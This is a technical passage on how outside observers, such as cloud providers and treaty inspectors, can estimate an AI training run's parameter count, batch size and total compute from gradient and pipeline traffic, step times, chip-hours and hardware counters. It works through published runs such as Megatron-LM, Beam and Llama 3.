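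Compression has the opposite effect. *ZeRO++* (2023) describes a version of sharded training that sends parameters at half their usual size and gradients at a quarter. It also keeps a second copy of the parameters within each machine, so the fetch for the backward pass causes no traffic between machines. Together these changes cut traffic between machines to a quarter, which brings k down from 6 to 1.5 if parameters and gradients were originally two bytes each. An observer who assumed plain data parallelism with two-byte gradients would estimate the model at less than half its real size.

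### Reduction inside the switches

Some network switches can add up gradients themselves. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026), a survey of computing inside networks, describes NVIDIA's version, SHARP, which is built into its InfiniBand switches. Each accelerator sends its gradients to the switch once, and the switch returns the total.

In the 16-accelerator example, each accelerator would send 16 GB per step instead of 30. *Flare* (2021), which proposes a more flexible switch of this kind, puts the saving at a factor of two, which is nearly exact for large jobs. With only two replicas, the switch saves no bytes, because a ring of two also sends the gradients just once. *NetReduce* (2020) derives the same result for transfer time, where the bandwidth-dependent part of the saving is proportional to (d − 2)/d, which is zero for two machines with one GPU each.

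Since each accelerator now sends P × b bytes, the inverted formula is:

N = V × G / (d × b)

Mistakenly applying the ring formula to the 16 GB would give 4.3 billion parameters, a little over half the true number. A cloud provider can check whether its switches have the feature turned on, but an inspector who receives only byte counts would have to ask.

For sharded training, it also matters whether the log counts bytes sent or received. *INC-MoE* (2026), a study of faster communication for running mixture-of-experts models, calculates the difference for an all-gather. In a ring of 16 accelerators that assemble 16 GB of parameters, each accelerator sends 15 GB and receives 15 GB. If the switch makes the copies, each accelerator sends only its own 1 GB but still receives 15 GB. A log of sent bytes alone would then miss most of the transfer. Comparing bytes sent and received would show whether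 the switch made the copies, because each accelerator in a ring always sends as much as it receives.

### Separating gradients from other traffic

All of these formulas require separating the gradient traffic from other traffic, and it can be a very small part of what an accelerator sends. Li and colleagues predicted the bytes for each type of traffic in GPT-style models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, using the model's dimensions and parallel layout, and the predictions closely matched the measurements. Tensor parallelism accounted for more than 99% of the total.

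Their formulas explain why the share is so high. Each layer performs six tensor-parallel all-reduces for every micro-batch: the usual four, and two more because the software repeats the forward pass to save memory. Each all-reduce carries activations for every token in the micro-batch. A standard transformer layer of width h has about 12h² parameters, so the ratio of tensor-parallel to gradient traffic, for two-byte numbers, simplifies to:

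B × (t − 1) / (2 × h × (d − 1))

Here B is the batch size in tokens and t is the degree of tensor parallelism. The 39-billion-parameter model has a width of 8,192, and Li and colleagues list its maximum batch as 1,536 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens. With four-way tensor parallelism and two replicas, the ratio is about 580 to 1.

The ratio of tensor-parallel to gradient traffic depends heavily on the number of replicas. Most of the experiments used only two because few GPUs were available. Li and colleagues expect gradient traffic to remain minor in larger runs, which is reasonable if the batch grows with the number of replicas. If 64 replicas instead shared the same 3.1 million tokens, the ratio would fall to about 9 to 1.

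The small number of replicas also limits how well the experiments test the gradient formula. With two replicas, the factor 2(d − 1)/d equals 1, so the bytes sent equal the gradient size, and a measurement can't confirm that the factor is right. The listed layout for the 145-billion-parameter model has a single replica, which would have no gradients to synchronize. Camilli's run with four replicas is a better test of the factor, though on a far smaller model.

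*Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, gives a breakdown detailed enough to try the estimate. It reports measurements from one accelerator during a single step of a GPT-style model with a nominal 3 billion parameters. The job ran on 32 GPUs as four replicas, each with four pipeline stages and two-way tensor parallelism.

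| Traffic type | Volume in one step |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | About 85 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | About 1 GB |
| Gradient synchronization | 741 MB |
| Embedding-table synchronization | 96 MB |

The embedding table converts tokens to vectors. The first and last pipeline stages both use it, so they have to combine their gradients for it separately.

The 741 MB is the size of the gradients before the ring factor, which raises the bytes sent to about 1.1 GB. Research papers call both quantities "traffic volume", and confusing them can cause an error of up to a factor of two. With the ring factor included, the accelerator sends about 87 GB in total. An observer who mistook all of it for gradient traffic would calculate 87 × 32 / (2 × 3 × 2), or 232 billion parameters, almost 80 times too many.

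A monitor on the network switches would normally miss the tensor-parallel traffic, but it would still record the pipeline transfers. In this job, those are about as large as the gradient traffic, so including them would nearly double the estimate. In mixture-of-experts models, tokens sent to and from the experts add more traffic.

The timing of traffic within a step helps separate the types. Li and colleagues recorded the traffic of one GPU while training the 145-billion-parameter model and found regular bursts of communication between periods of computation. An accelerator that processes m micro-batches goes through 2m similar blocks per step, one for each forward pass and one for each backward pass. Each block contains several tensor-parallel exchanges and one pipeline transfer, which take about the same time in every block. Gradient synchronization happens only once per step and between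 different partners, which Jiang and colleagues can identify from flow records.

The gradient traffic of the 3-billion-parameter job alone gives an estimate of 1.11 × 32 / (2 × 3 × 2), or 2.96 billion parameters. The model is slightly smaller than its name suggests. Its 54 layers of width 2,000 contain about 2.6 billion parameters, and the embedding table brings the total to about 2.7 billion. The estimate is therefore about 10% too high, probably because the measured accelerator belongs to the first pipeline stage, which holds the embedding table in addition to a quarter of the layers. Adding up the traffic of all four stages would reduce the error to about 4%, since the sum would still count the table twice.

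An outside observer could have made this estimate only if the job's placement sent gradients between machines. By default, the training software kept both tensor-parallel groups and gradient synchronization inside machines of eight GPUs and split only the pipeline stages across machines. A monitor on the network would have recorded the pipeline transfers and the embedding-table exchange, but none of the 741 MB. Li and colleagues also tried a custom placement that kept tensor and pipeline traffic inside the machines and put the replicas in different ones. With that placement, the observer could have seen the gradient traffic and used the formula.

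## From pipeline traffic and step time to batch size

The observer also needs B, the number of tokens in a batch, to turn a parameter count into training compute. In ordinary data parallelism, the gradient traffic contains no information about B, because accelerators synchronize only once per step. A run with 16 micro-batches per step sends as many gradient bytes as a run with 8.

A larger batch makes the step longer, but not always in proportion. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) trained a 19-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs, each holding a full copy of the model, and changed only the number of micro-batches. As the batch grew from 131,072 to 4.2 million tokens, the gradient payload stayed the same. Model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of peak speed spent on arithmetic the model requires, rose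 from 25.2% to 41.4%, probably because each synchronization and update was spread over more work. The largest batch, 32 times the size of the smallest, must therefore have taken only about 19 times as long.

### Repeated fetches in sharded training

Fully sharded training can be an exception, because the repeated parameter fetches that distort an estimate of N also let the observer count micro-batches. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) puts total traffic at 3/2 times the number of micro-batches, relative to plain data parallelism, if the software also combines gradients after each micro-batch. Eight micro-batches would therefore produce 12 times as much traffic as plain data parallelism.

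The count depends on settings that an outsider can't see. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a mixture-of-experts model, describes a run that combined gradients within groups of accelerators after every micro-batch. But in 22 of the 51 mixture-of-experts layers, the software fetched the expert parameters only once per step and kept them in memory. An observer who counted those fetches would conclude that the step had a single micro-batch.

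Even a correct count gives only the number of micro-batches. A layer's parameters take up the same number of bytes whether the micro-batch has 2,000 tokens or 30,000, so the observer can't calculate the batch size.

Pipeline messages depend on the number of tokens, but jobs with repeated fetches often have no pipeline. *Breadth-First Pipeline Parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2022) explains that pipelines need many micro-batches, so repeating the fetches for each one requires too much communication. Its proposed schedule runs all the micro-batches through one group of layers before starting the next, so one fetch is enough for all of them. This makes it practical to combine fetching with a pipeline, but it also removes the repetition that an observer could count.

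### Counting tokens in pipeline messages

A pipeline stage sends its activations for each micro-batch to the next stage as one message, with one vector per token. The size of a message is:

M = tokens per micro-batch × h × a

Here h is the model's width and a is the number of bytes per activation value. If each of d replicas sends m such messages per step in the forward direction, the batch size is:

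B = d × m × M / (h × a)

The number of messages gives the number of micro-batches, but the batch size depends only on the total bytes, m × M. Avesani and colleagues show that cutting the same tokens into smaller micro-batches leaves this total unchanged. Total bytes are also easier to measure than the number of messages, because a log can contain many more flows than messages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's communication software opened 16 network flows between each pair of GPUs to balance the load.

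*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) describes a 76.1-billion-parameter model in enough detail for a worked example. The model has 60 layers and a width of 10,240. It trained on 1,024 A100 GPUs as 32 replicas, each with four pipeline stages and eight-way tensor parallelism. The batch was 1,792 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 3.67 million tokens. If each micro-batch is one sequence, a replica processes 56 micro-batches per step, and a message with two-byte values is 2,048 × 10,240 × 2 bytes, or 41.9 MB.

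Network traffic can differ from this in two ways. First, all eight accelerators in a stage end up with the same activations. In a simple implementation, each sends the full 41.9 MB to its counterpart in the next stage, so the same data crosses the network eight times. Narayanan and colleagues instead have each accelerator send a different one-eighth slice, about 5.2 MB, and the receivers reassemble the full activations over their internal links. An observer who mistook a slice for the full message would calculate 256 tokens per micro-batch instead of 2,048.

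The other difference comes from interleaving, in which each accelerator holds several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. This shortens the idle time at the start and end of a step, but every micro-batch passes through each accelerator several times. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six micro-batches and three accelerators that hold two groups of layers each. Each accelerator runs 12 forward passes, so the first sends 12 messages to the second, and an observer who ignored interleaving would count 12 micro-batches instead of six.

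Activations sent from the last accelerator back to the first show that a pipeline is interleaved, since a simple pipeline sends none along that route. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) gives the number of transfers per forward pass as p × v − 1, where p is the number of accelerators in the pipeline and v is the number of layer groups on each. In Chu and colleagues' illustration, there are five transfers: two from the first accelerator to the second, two from the second to the third, and one from the third back to the first.

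If each accelerator holds v groups of layers, the return link from the last accelerator to the first carries (v − 1)/v times as many forward messages as the other links. Suppose the 76-billion-parameter model has three groups of five layers on each accelerator. Each accelerator but the last then sends 168 forward messages per step to the next, and the last sends 112 back to the first. The ratio is two thirds, so v is 3, and 168/3 gives the correct 56 micro-batches. Without dividing by v, the batch would appear to be 11 million tokens. The comparison is harder in a pipeline of only two accelerators because the return link joins the same pair.

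Long-context training can also split each sequence among several accelerators (context parallelism). Meta split sequences of 131,072 tokens 16 ways in the last stage of Llama 3 training, so each pipeline message covered only a sixteenth of a sequence. An observer can still get the right batch size by adding up the forward bytes of all the pipelines, because each token crosses each boundary once.

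### Estimating the width

The observer doesn't know h, but the parameter count narrows it down. The 12h² parameters in each layer of a standard transformer consist of about 4h² for attention and 8h² for the feed-forward part, so a model with l layers has:

N ≈ 12 × l × h²

Narayanan and colleagues give a longer formula that includes the embedding tables and smaller terms. For the 76-billion-parameter model, these add less than 1%.

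The number of layers is also unknown, but designers tend to increase width and depth together. In the ten models that Narayanan and colleagues list, from 1.7 billion to 1 trillion parameters, the width is between 96 and 200 times the number of layers. If r is this ratio, then h = (r × N/12)^(1/3). For 76.1 billion parameters, the width would be between about 8,500 and 10,800. The batch estimate is inversely proportional to the width, so the highest estimate would be about 1.3 times the lowest.

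Exact message sizes could narrow the range further. Nine of the ten models have widths that are multiples of 1,024, which leaves 9,216 and 10,240 as likely values. A full message of 41,943,040 bytes would contain 2,275.6 tokens at a width of 9,216 and exactly 2,048 at 10,240. Only 10,240 gives a whole number of tokens, and 2,048 is also a common sequence length. This test works only if the observer can remove packet headers and retransmitted data from the count.

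The ten models share one design, however, and other developers may choose different proportions. Making the feed-forward part larger or smaller relative to the width would change the factor of 12.

### Tokens from step time

The step period gives a second estimate of the batch size. Solving the relation between model arithmetic and chip time for B gives:

B = G × T × F × MFU / (6 × N)

Suppose 2,048 H100s train a 70-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps. Li and colleagues list the peak speed of this generation of chips as 989 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster could perform at most 2.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. At 40% MFU it performs 8.1 × 10¹⁸. Each token requires 6 × 70 billion FLOP, so the batch is about 19 million tokens.

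An error in the assumed MFU causes a proportional error in the estimated batch size, which would be 14.5 million tokens at 30% MFU and 24.1 million at 50%. The observer also has to know which number format the arithmetic uses, because the H100's peak speed doubles with 8-bit numbers.

Published utilization figures can mislead because some include repeated work. Narayanan and colleagues' runs repeated the forward pass to save memory, which raised the arithmetic from about 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. Counting this repeated work, the 76-billion-parameter model reached 45% of peak speed, which is its hardware FLOP utilization (HFU). The published speed and batch size imply that each step took about 16 seconds. An observer who used that step time and mistook 45% for the model FLOP utilization (MFU), which excludes repeated work, would estimate 5.0 million tokens per step, 37% too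 many.

### Solving for utilization

If pipeline traffic is visible, the observer doesn't have to assume an MFU. The messages give B, and the step-time equation then gives the utilization:

MFU = 6 × N × B / (G × F × T)

For the 76-billion-parameter model, this is 6 × 76.1 billion × 3.67 million, divided by 1,024 × 312 trillion × 16, or about 33%.

The result also helps catch mistakes in reading the messages. An observer who missed the interleaving would calculate an MFU of 98%, which is far too high for a real training run. Mistaking slices for full messages would give 4%, which should raise suspicion, although a badly tuned job could be that slow. Making both mistakes would give 12%, which might well pass unnoticed.

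Message counts can also partly explain utilization. Li and colleagues estimate the idle share of a step in a simple pipeline as (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m). With 16 stages, accelerators would be idle for 48% of the step with 16 micro-batches and 19% with 64. Interleaving divides this share by roughly v. If the calculated MFU were 70% in a job whose pipeline should be idle half the time, at least one input must be wrong.

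Errors in N partly cancel in the compute estimate, because the observer also uses N to estimate the width. Suppose the observer mistakes two-byte gradients for four-byte ones and halves N. If the observer assumes a fixed ratio of width to depth, the width estimate falls by 21% and the batch estimate rises by 26%. The compute estimate, which is proportional to N × B, is then 37% too low instead of 50%.

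Solving for MFU requires several assumptions:

- The observer has the right parameter count, which depends on the gradient format and the number of replicas.
- The model has roughly standard proportions, so that N gives a good estimate of the width.
- The activation format is known. If the software sent one-byte activations and the observer assumed two, the batch estimate would be half the true value.
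- The observer has correctly identified any slicing and interleaving.
- The peak speed F matches the number format of the arithmetic.
- Every token uses every parameter once, and attention over long contexts adds little to 6N.
- The pipeline boundary crosses a monitored network, and the batch size is constant over the measured steps.

### When no pipeline traffic is visible

Many jobs have no visible pipeline traffic. A model may be small enough to fit on one machine without a pipeline, or all its stages may be inside one scale-up domain. This leaves only the step-time equation, which can't separate B from MFU.

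For example, suppose 2,048 H100s are in machines of eight, and each machine holds one replica split by tensor parallelism. The network carries only gradient traffic between the 256 replicas. The three configurations below would produce the same records:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step period | 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Gradient traffic per accelerator per step | 34.9 GB | 34.9 GB | 34.9 GB |
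| Parameters | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 billion |
| Bytes per gradient value | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| MFU | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Tokens per step | 19.3 million | 9.6 million | 38.6 million |
| Compute per step (FLOP) | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.1 × 10¹⁸ |

A and B have the same model and differ only in efficiency. After 30 days, A would have trained on 5.0 trillion tokens and used 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while B would have reached half of each total. In the network log, time B's accelerators spend waiting for data or running poorly tuned code looks the same as computation. Power readings might show some of the waiting, but not if the chips were busy with repeated or dummy calculations.

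A and C used the same amount of compute, although one model is twice the size of the other. Halving N doubles the batch that fits in the same chip time, so the product of N and batch size stays the same.

The observer can still set an upper limit on the batch size. At 100% MFU, a 70-billion-parameter model could process 48 million tokens in each 10-second step. The observer can't get a useful lower limit from the traffic, because the accelerators could have been idle for any part of the step.

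Watching for changes during the run helps only a little. Chu and colleagues report that Meta raised the batch size, the sequence length and the number of GPUs during Llama 3 training. If only the batch size increased, an observer would see longer steps with the same gradient traffic, but the ratio of the step periods would not give the ratio of the batch sizes. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, a 32-fold increase in batch size made the step period only 19 times longer.

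## From allocation size and running time to training compute

Without usable pipeline traffic, an observer can still estimate training compute from billing records, using the chip-time formula:

C = G × R × F × u

Here G is the number of accelerators, R the running time, F the peak speed of one accelerator and u its utilization.

### The ceiling at full utilization

Utilization can't exceed 1, so training compute can't exceed G × R × F. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that the peak speed is a physical limit for the H100. The chip has 132 processors, each of which can perform 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle in 16-bit arithmetic, and its clock runs at up to 1.83 billion cycles per second for this work. Multiplying these three numbers gives 989 trillion FLOP per second.

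One H100 can therefore perform at most 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for extra duties under the EU's AI Act, takes at least 2.8 million H100-hours, or 7.0 million at 40% utilization. A cluster of 2,048 H100s would take 57 days at full speed and 143 days at 40% utilization.

A customer who held those 2,048 chips for 50 days can't have performed 10²⁵ FLOP on them in 16-bit arithmetic, whatever software they ran. This ceiling is the strongest statement an outsider can make from such records. It can only be too high, while every other estimate requires a guess about the model's size, layout or efficiency, which could make the result too high or too low. Customers can do little to manipulate the ceiling, since extra traffic or dummy calculations don't change the number of chips or hours.

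The ceiling can't show that a run crossed a threshold, because an allocation of 4 million H100-hours may have produced 10²⁵ FLOP or almost none. The ceiling also covers only the chips in the records, so it misses any earlier training of the same model with another provider.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the same argument to a whole data center. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors verify as much of it as they can, and the operator then argues that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days, and a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic needs only 1.4 million. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to verify more than 93% of the site's chip-hours.

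Chips don't reach the ceiling even when they do nothing but multiply matrices. When Pedersen and colleagues multiplied large 16-bit matrices on an H100, its clock averaged 1.35 billion cycles per second, 74% of the maximum, because the chip slows down to limit its power and temperature. Epoch AI, in an older guide, considers utilization above 75% very unlikely even on a single GPU. An observer could use 75% as a practical limit, which raises the minimum for 10²⁵ FLOP to 3.7 million H100-hours, but a chip with better cooling might exceed 75%.

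### Peak speed and number formats

Chips compute faster on numbers with fewer bits, so the ceiling depends on the number format. The table gives the peak speed of three NVIDIA chips and the minimum chip-hours needed for 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Chip | Format | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | Minimum chip-hours for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 989 | 2.8 million |
| H100 | 8-bit | 1,979 | 1.4 million |
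| GB300 | 16-bit | 2,500 | 1.1 million |
| GB300 | 8-bit | 5,000 | 560,000 |
| GB300 | 4-bit | 15,000 | 190,000 |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4,000 | 690,000 |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17,500 | 160,000 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 79,000 |

The speed gap between number formats has grown in newer chips. Mistaking 16-bit arithmetic for 8-bit doubles the compute estimate on an H100. On a Rubin chip, according to NVIDIA's specifications, the same mistake multiplies the estimate by more than four, and mistaking 16-bit for 4-bit multiplies it by almost nine.

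NVIDIA lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, twice the figure in the table. The higher figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which half of the parameters are zero and the chip skips them. Ordinary training doesn't use sparsity, so using the listed figure would double the compute estimate. The table's 16-bit and 8-bit speeds for the GB300 are likewise half of what NVIDIA lists, then divided by 72 because NVIDIA lists them for a rack of 72 chips.

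An observer who doesn't know the format can still put an upper limit on the compute by assuming the shortest format the chip supports. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, recommends a version of this for chips that run several models in different formats at once, while accepting that it may overstate the total.

The overstatement can be large, because developers don't run all of a model's arithmetic in the shortest format. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) describes NVIDIA's 4-bit training recipe, which keeps about 15% of the linear layers (the large matrix multiplications) at higher precision because training failed when every one of them used 4 bits. To find the effective peak of such a mixture, Pedersen and colleagues add up the time that each part would take at its own peak speed.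 If 85% of the arithmetic on a GB300 used 4 bits and 15% used 16 bits, the effective peak would be:

1 / (0.85/15,000 + 0.15/2,500) ≈ 8,600 trillion FLOP per second

This is little more than half of the 4-bit peak, because the slow 15% takes up more than half of the time.

Shorter formats also give less than their nominal speed-up. On a GB200, the chip before the GB300, Pedersen and colleagues found that large matrix multiplications ran about 1.8 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, and about 3.4 times as fast in 4-bit, compared with 2 and 4 times in the specifications. Whole training runs gain less than isolated multiplications. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes software for training on consumer GPUs, reports that 8-bit formats sped up training by about 50% for sufficiently large models.

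A utilization figure therefore means little without the peak speed used to calculate it. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200s that normally mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic but switched to 16-bit alone during debugging. The speed in FLOP per second stayed about the same, and reported utilization rose only because the 16-bit peak is lower.

Some developers avoid the problem by always dividing by the 16-bit peak. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does this for 4-bit training and labels the result "BF16 MFU", after a common 16-bit format. An observer who multiplied that percentage by a GB200's 4-bit peak, which NVIDIA gives as 10,000 trillion FLOP per second, would get four times the true compute.

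### Utilization in practice

Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, uses the chip-time formula for models whose developers publish their hardware but not their architecture or data. Its *Estimation* page gives 30% to 50% as typical utilization for large distributed training runs. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models of the same period. For example, OpenAI trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 V100-days. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, so an assumed utilization of 30% gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

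Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the assumed utilization makes the hardware method less accurate. It labels a hardware estimate with unknown utilization "Confident", which means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, since it doesn't require developers to disclose their architecture or the size of their training data. They give a wider range for utilization, 20% to 60%, and cite earlier work in which the two methods' estimates never differed by more than a factor of two.

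Several figures from 2025 and 2026 are below both ranges:

| Training | Chips | Model FLOP utilization (MFU) |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's internal clusters, two-week average | Not stated | About 20% |
| 608 jobs of an NVIDIA research group, average | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25% |
| The 49 of those jobs that used 1,024 GPUs | 1,024 H100s | 35% |
| The nine largest of those jobs | 5,888 H100s | 14% |
| *EngGPT2*, pretraining | A100s | 21%, with peaks of 31% |
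| *Beam*, pretraining | 6,144 GB300s | 18%, or 21% at steady speed |
| *Beam*, later training on texts of 32,000 tokens | GB300s | 14% |
| *Beam*, later training on texts of 512,000 tokens | GB300s | 8% |

The first four rows come from Pedersen and colleagues, who consider 35% to 50% utilization healthy and the 20% average a sign of waste. The other rows come from *EngGPT2* (2026) and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describe the training of two openly documented language models. The 21% for *EngGPT2* covers pretraining, the long first phase on general text. Utilization stayed well below 10% in its final phase, which trains the model to follow instructions.

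Part of the difference from Epoch AI's range may come from mixture-of-experts models such as *Beam*, which perform little arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Hardware also affects utilization. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for Chinese developers using H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower links between chips. Developers with good utilization may also be more likely to publish it. For an unknown job, a range of 10% to 50% fits the recent figures better than 30% to 50%, so the highest compute estimate is five times the lowest.

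### Recomputation and hardware counters

These percentages exclude repeated computation. If the software repeats the whole forward pass to save memory, as in Narayanan and colleagues' runs, the chips do a third more arithmetic than the 6ND estimate. A job with a hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) of 40% would then have an MFU of 30%.

The difference is between zero and a third, depending on how much computation the software repeats. *Beam*'s pretraining repeated none, while its reinforcement learning on long texts repeated the whole forward pass. The ceiling covers any repeated work. For an estimate below the ceiling, the observer has to decide whether the total includes repeated work and choose the utilization to match.

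A provider with access to the chips' performance counters may not need to assume a utilization. Pedersen and colleagues estimate utilization by multiplying the share of clock cycles in which the matrix hardware is busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum. Their method requires no information about the model and no change to the customer's software. In tests on single matrix multiplications, the estimate was usually within a few percentage points of the true utilization.

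On the 608 training jobs, the average was almost the same by counters (25.0%) as by the training software's reports (25.1%), but individual jobs differed by 6 points on average. Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the reports. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported an MFU of 54%, while the counters showed 26%. The software had assumed that the model's experts worked on vectors four times as long as they were. With the correct length, the MFU was 18%. The reported figure was three times too high even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone, so an auditor shouldn't rely on a customer's MFU without checking it.

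Counters measure something closer to HFU than MFU, because they include repeated work. They also include padding. When a matrix doesn't divide evenly into the blocks that the hardware processes, the software fills the gaps with zeros, and the hardware multiplies those too. For large matrices with convenient dimensions, this added 2% to 3% on average and at most about 9%. The provider also needs to know the number format to convert busy cycles into FLOP, because counters don't show it.

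### Idle time, restarts and other jobs

Developers usually measure MFU while training is running, but billing records also include the hours when it isn't. The *Beam* run shows how much this can matter. The company Reflection pretrained the model on 6,144 GB300s for 21.9 days, mostly in 16-bit arithmetic. The report puts the peak speed of its version of the chip at 2,250 trillion FLOP per second, so the ceiling is:

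6,144 × 21.9 × 86,400 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so 6ND gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 13% of the run's ceiling.

The published efficiency figures explain nearly all of this. While training ran smoothly, the MFU was 21%. The job restarted 103 times and typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed, which lowered the average MFU to 18%. Only 77% of the 21.9 days went into training steps that contributed to the final model. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, or 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 9% more than 6ND.

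An observer who knew only the chips used and the number of days, and assumed 40% utilization, would have estimated 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the true figure and just above the EU threshold. At 30%, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the estimate would still have been more than twice the true figure. The most cautious upper bound, based on 4-bit arithmetic, would have been 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 50 times the true figure.

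The missing 23% of the time had several causes. For 1.7 days, the company used the cluster for something else. A typical restart took about ten minutes to reach the next training step. Each crash also lost the steps since the last saved copy of the model, and the job had to repeat them. The chips performed the arithmetic for those lost steps, but the 6ND total leaves it out because 6ND counts each token once.

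These losses vary widely from run to run. After Reflection fixed several infrastructure problems, the productive share rose to 92% for the last 3.4 days. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that, during Meta's Llama 3 training, hardware failures every three hours lowered utilization by only about 1%.

The chip count can also be wrong. *Beam* used 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and gave the rest to lower-priority jobs, which had to give them up if the main job needed a spare. An observer who counted whole racks would have counted 6,912 chips instead of 6,144, an overestimate of 12.5%.

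Errors are larger when the records cover a customer's whole account. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If chip-hours were proportional to spending, treating all of an account's research chip-hours as one training run would overstate the run's compute by a factor of four to ten.

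Developers' own GPU-hour totals tend to leave out tests, retries and discarded runs. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), for example, lists about 53,000 GPU-hours, counting only the versions that led to its released model. A provider's bill would include the excluded work, so the two totals can differ even when both are accurate.

### What traffic adds to chip-hours

Network records can show which chips worked together. Suppose a customer held 2,048 H100s for 100 days, which at 16-bit precision could have performed at most 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the flow records show two groups of 1,024 chips that never exchanged data, each group has a ceiling of 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so neither could have reached 10²⁵ alone. If all 2,048 chips combined gradients in every step, they were running a single job, and its ceiling is the full 1.75 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

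Evidence that chips worked together is stronger than evidence that they didn't, because two groups can train one model while exchanging parameters rarely or through shared storage. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that wants to hide a training run to spread it across sites. One run can also look like several jobs over time. Each of *Beam*'s 103 restarts would probably look like a new job in a network log, and an observer who didn't join them would count one training run as more than a hundred short ones. Seeing the same machines and the same gradient traffic per step after each restart would suggest one run, although a new model with the same architecture would look identical.

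Gradient synchronization stops during a crash or while the cluster is doing other work, so the observer can also identify those hours from the traffic and subtract them from the running time. For *Beam*, this would have removed the 1.7 days of other use and the waiting after each crash, but not the repeated steps, which produce the same traffic as any others.

Within a step, communication can limit the time left for computation. If chips stand idle while they combine gradients, and this takes E seconds of a step that lasts T seconds, then:

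u ≤ 1 − E/T

If synchronization takes three seconds of a ten-second step, utilization can't exceed 70%, so the ceiling falls by 30%. One team that Pedersen and colleagues worked with had left a debugging option on, which made chips exchange slow extra messages before each gradient exchange. The matrix hardware was idle for most of every step, and turning the option off raised utilization 2.5-fold. In a case like this, the formula would lower the ceiling considerably.

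The formula fails when communication and computation overlap. The software can send the gradients for the last layers while the chips are still computing those for earlier layers. *Beam*'s training software sent gradients in portions during the backward pass and fetched updated parameters during the next forward pass. With this overlap, the same three seconds of traffic could coincide with three seconds of full-speed computation, and the limit would return to nearly 100%.

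An observer usually can't tell from network traffic alone whether the chips were waiting. A burst that starts early in the backward pass suggests that communication overlapped with computation, but a burst near the end of the step doesn't prove that the chips were idle. A cautious observer would therefore lower the ceiling only for pauses confirmed by a second measurement, such as power draw.

Finally, an observer can use traffic to check what a customer declares. Suppose the customer used 2,048 H100s for 30 days and reports training a model with 70 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The observer can check the parameter count against the gradient traffic. The declared figures imply 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, or 40% of the 16-bit ceiling, which is plausible. If pipeline traffic is visible, the observer can also use the batch size to estimate utilization separately and compare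 the result with the 40%.

If the customer had reported only 1 trillion tokens, the implied utilization would be 8%. The customer might have trained on more tokens than it declared, or run other work on the same chips. But *Beam*'s training on its longest texts also had an MFU of 8%, so a low figure justifies asking for more records but isn't evidence of a false declaration.

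## A full estimate worked through: Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published unusually full details of how it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, so the run is a good test of every step from traffic to training compute. Meta didn't publish a network log, so the traffic figures below are calculated from the published configuration with the formulas in the previous sections. Turning them back into 405 billion parameters therefore only confirms that the arithmetic is consistent. How much the estimate changes when an observer guesses wrong matters more. Total compute is a fairer test, because Meta reported GPU-hours separately from training FLOP.

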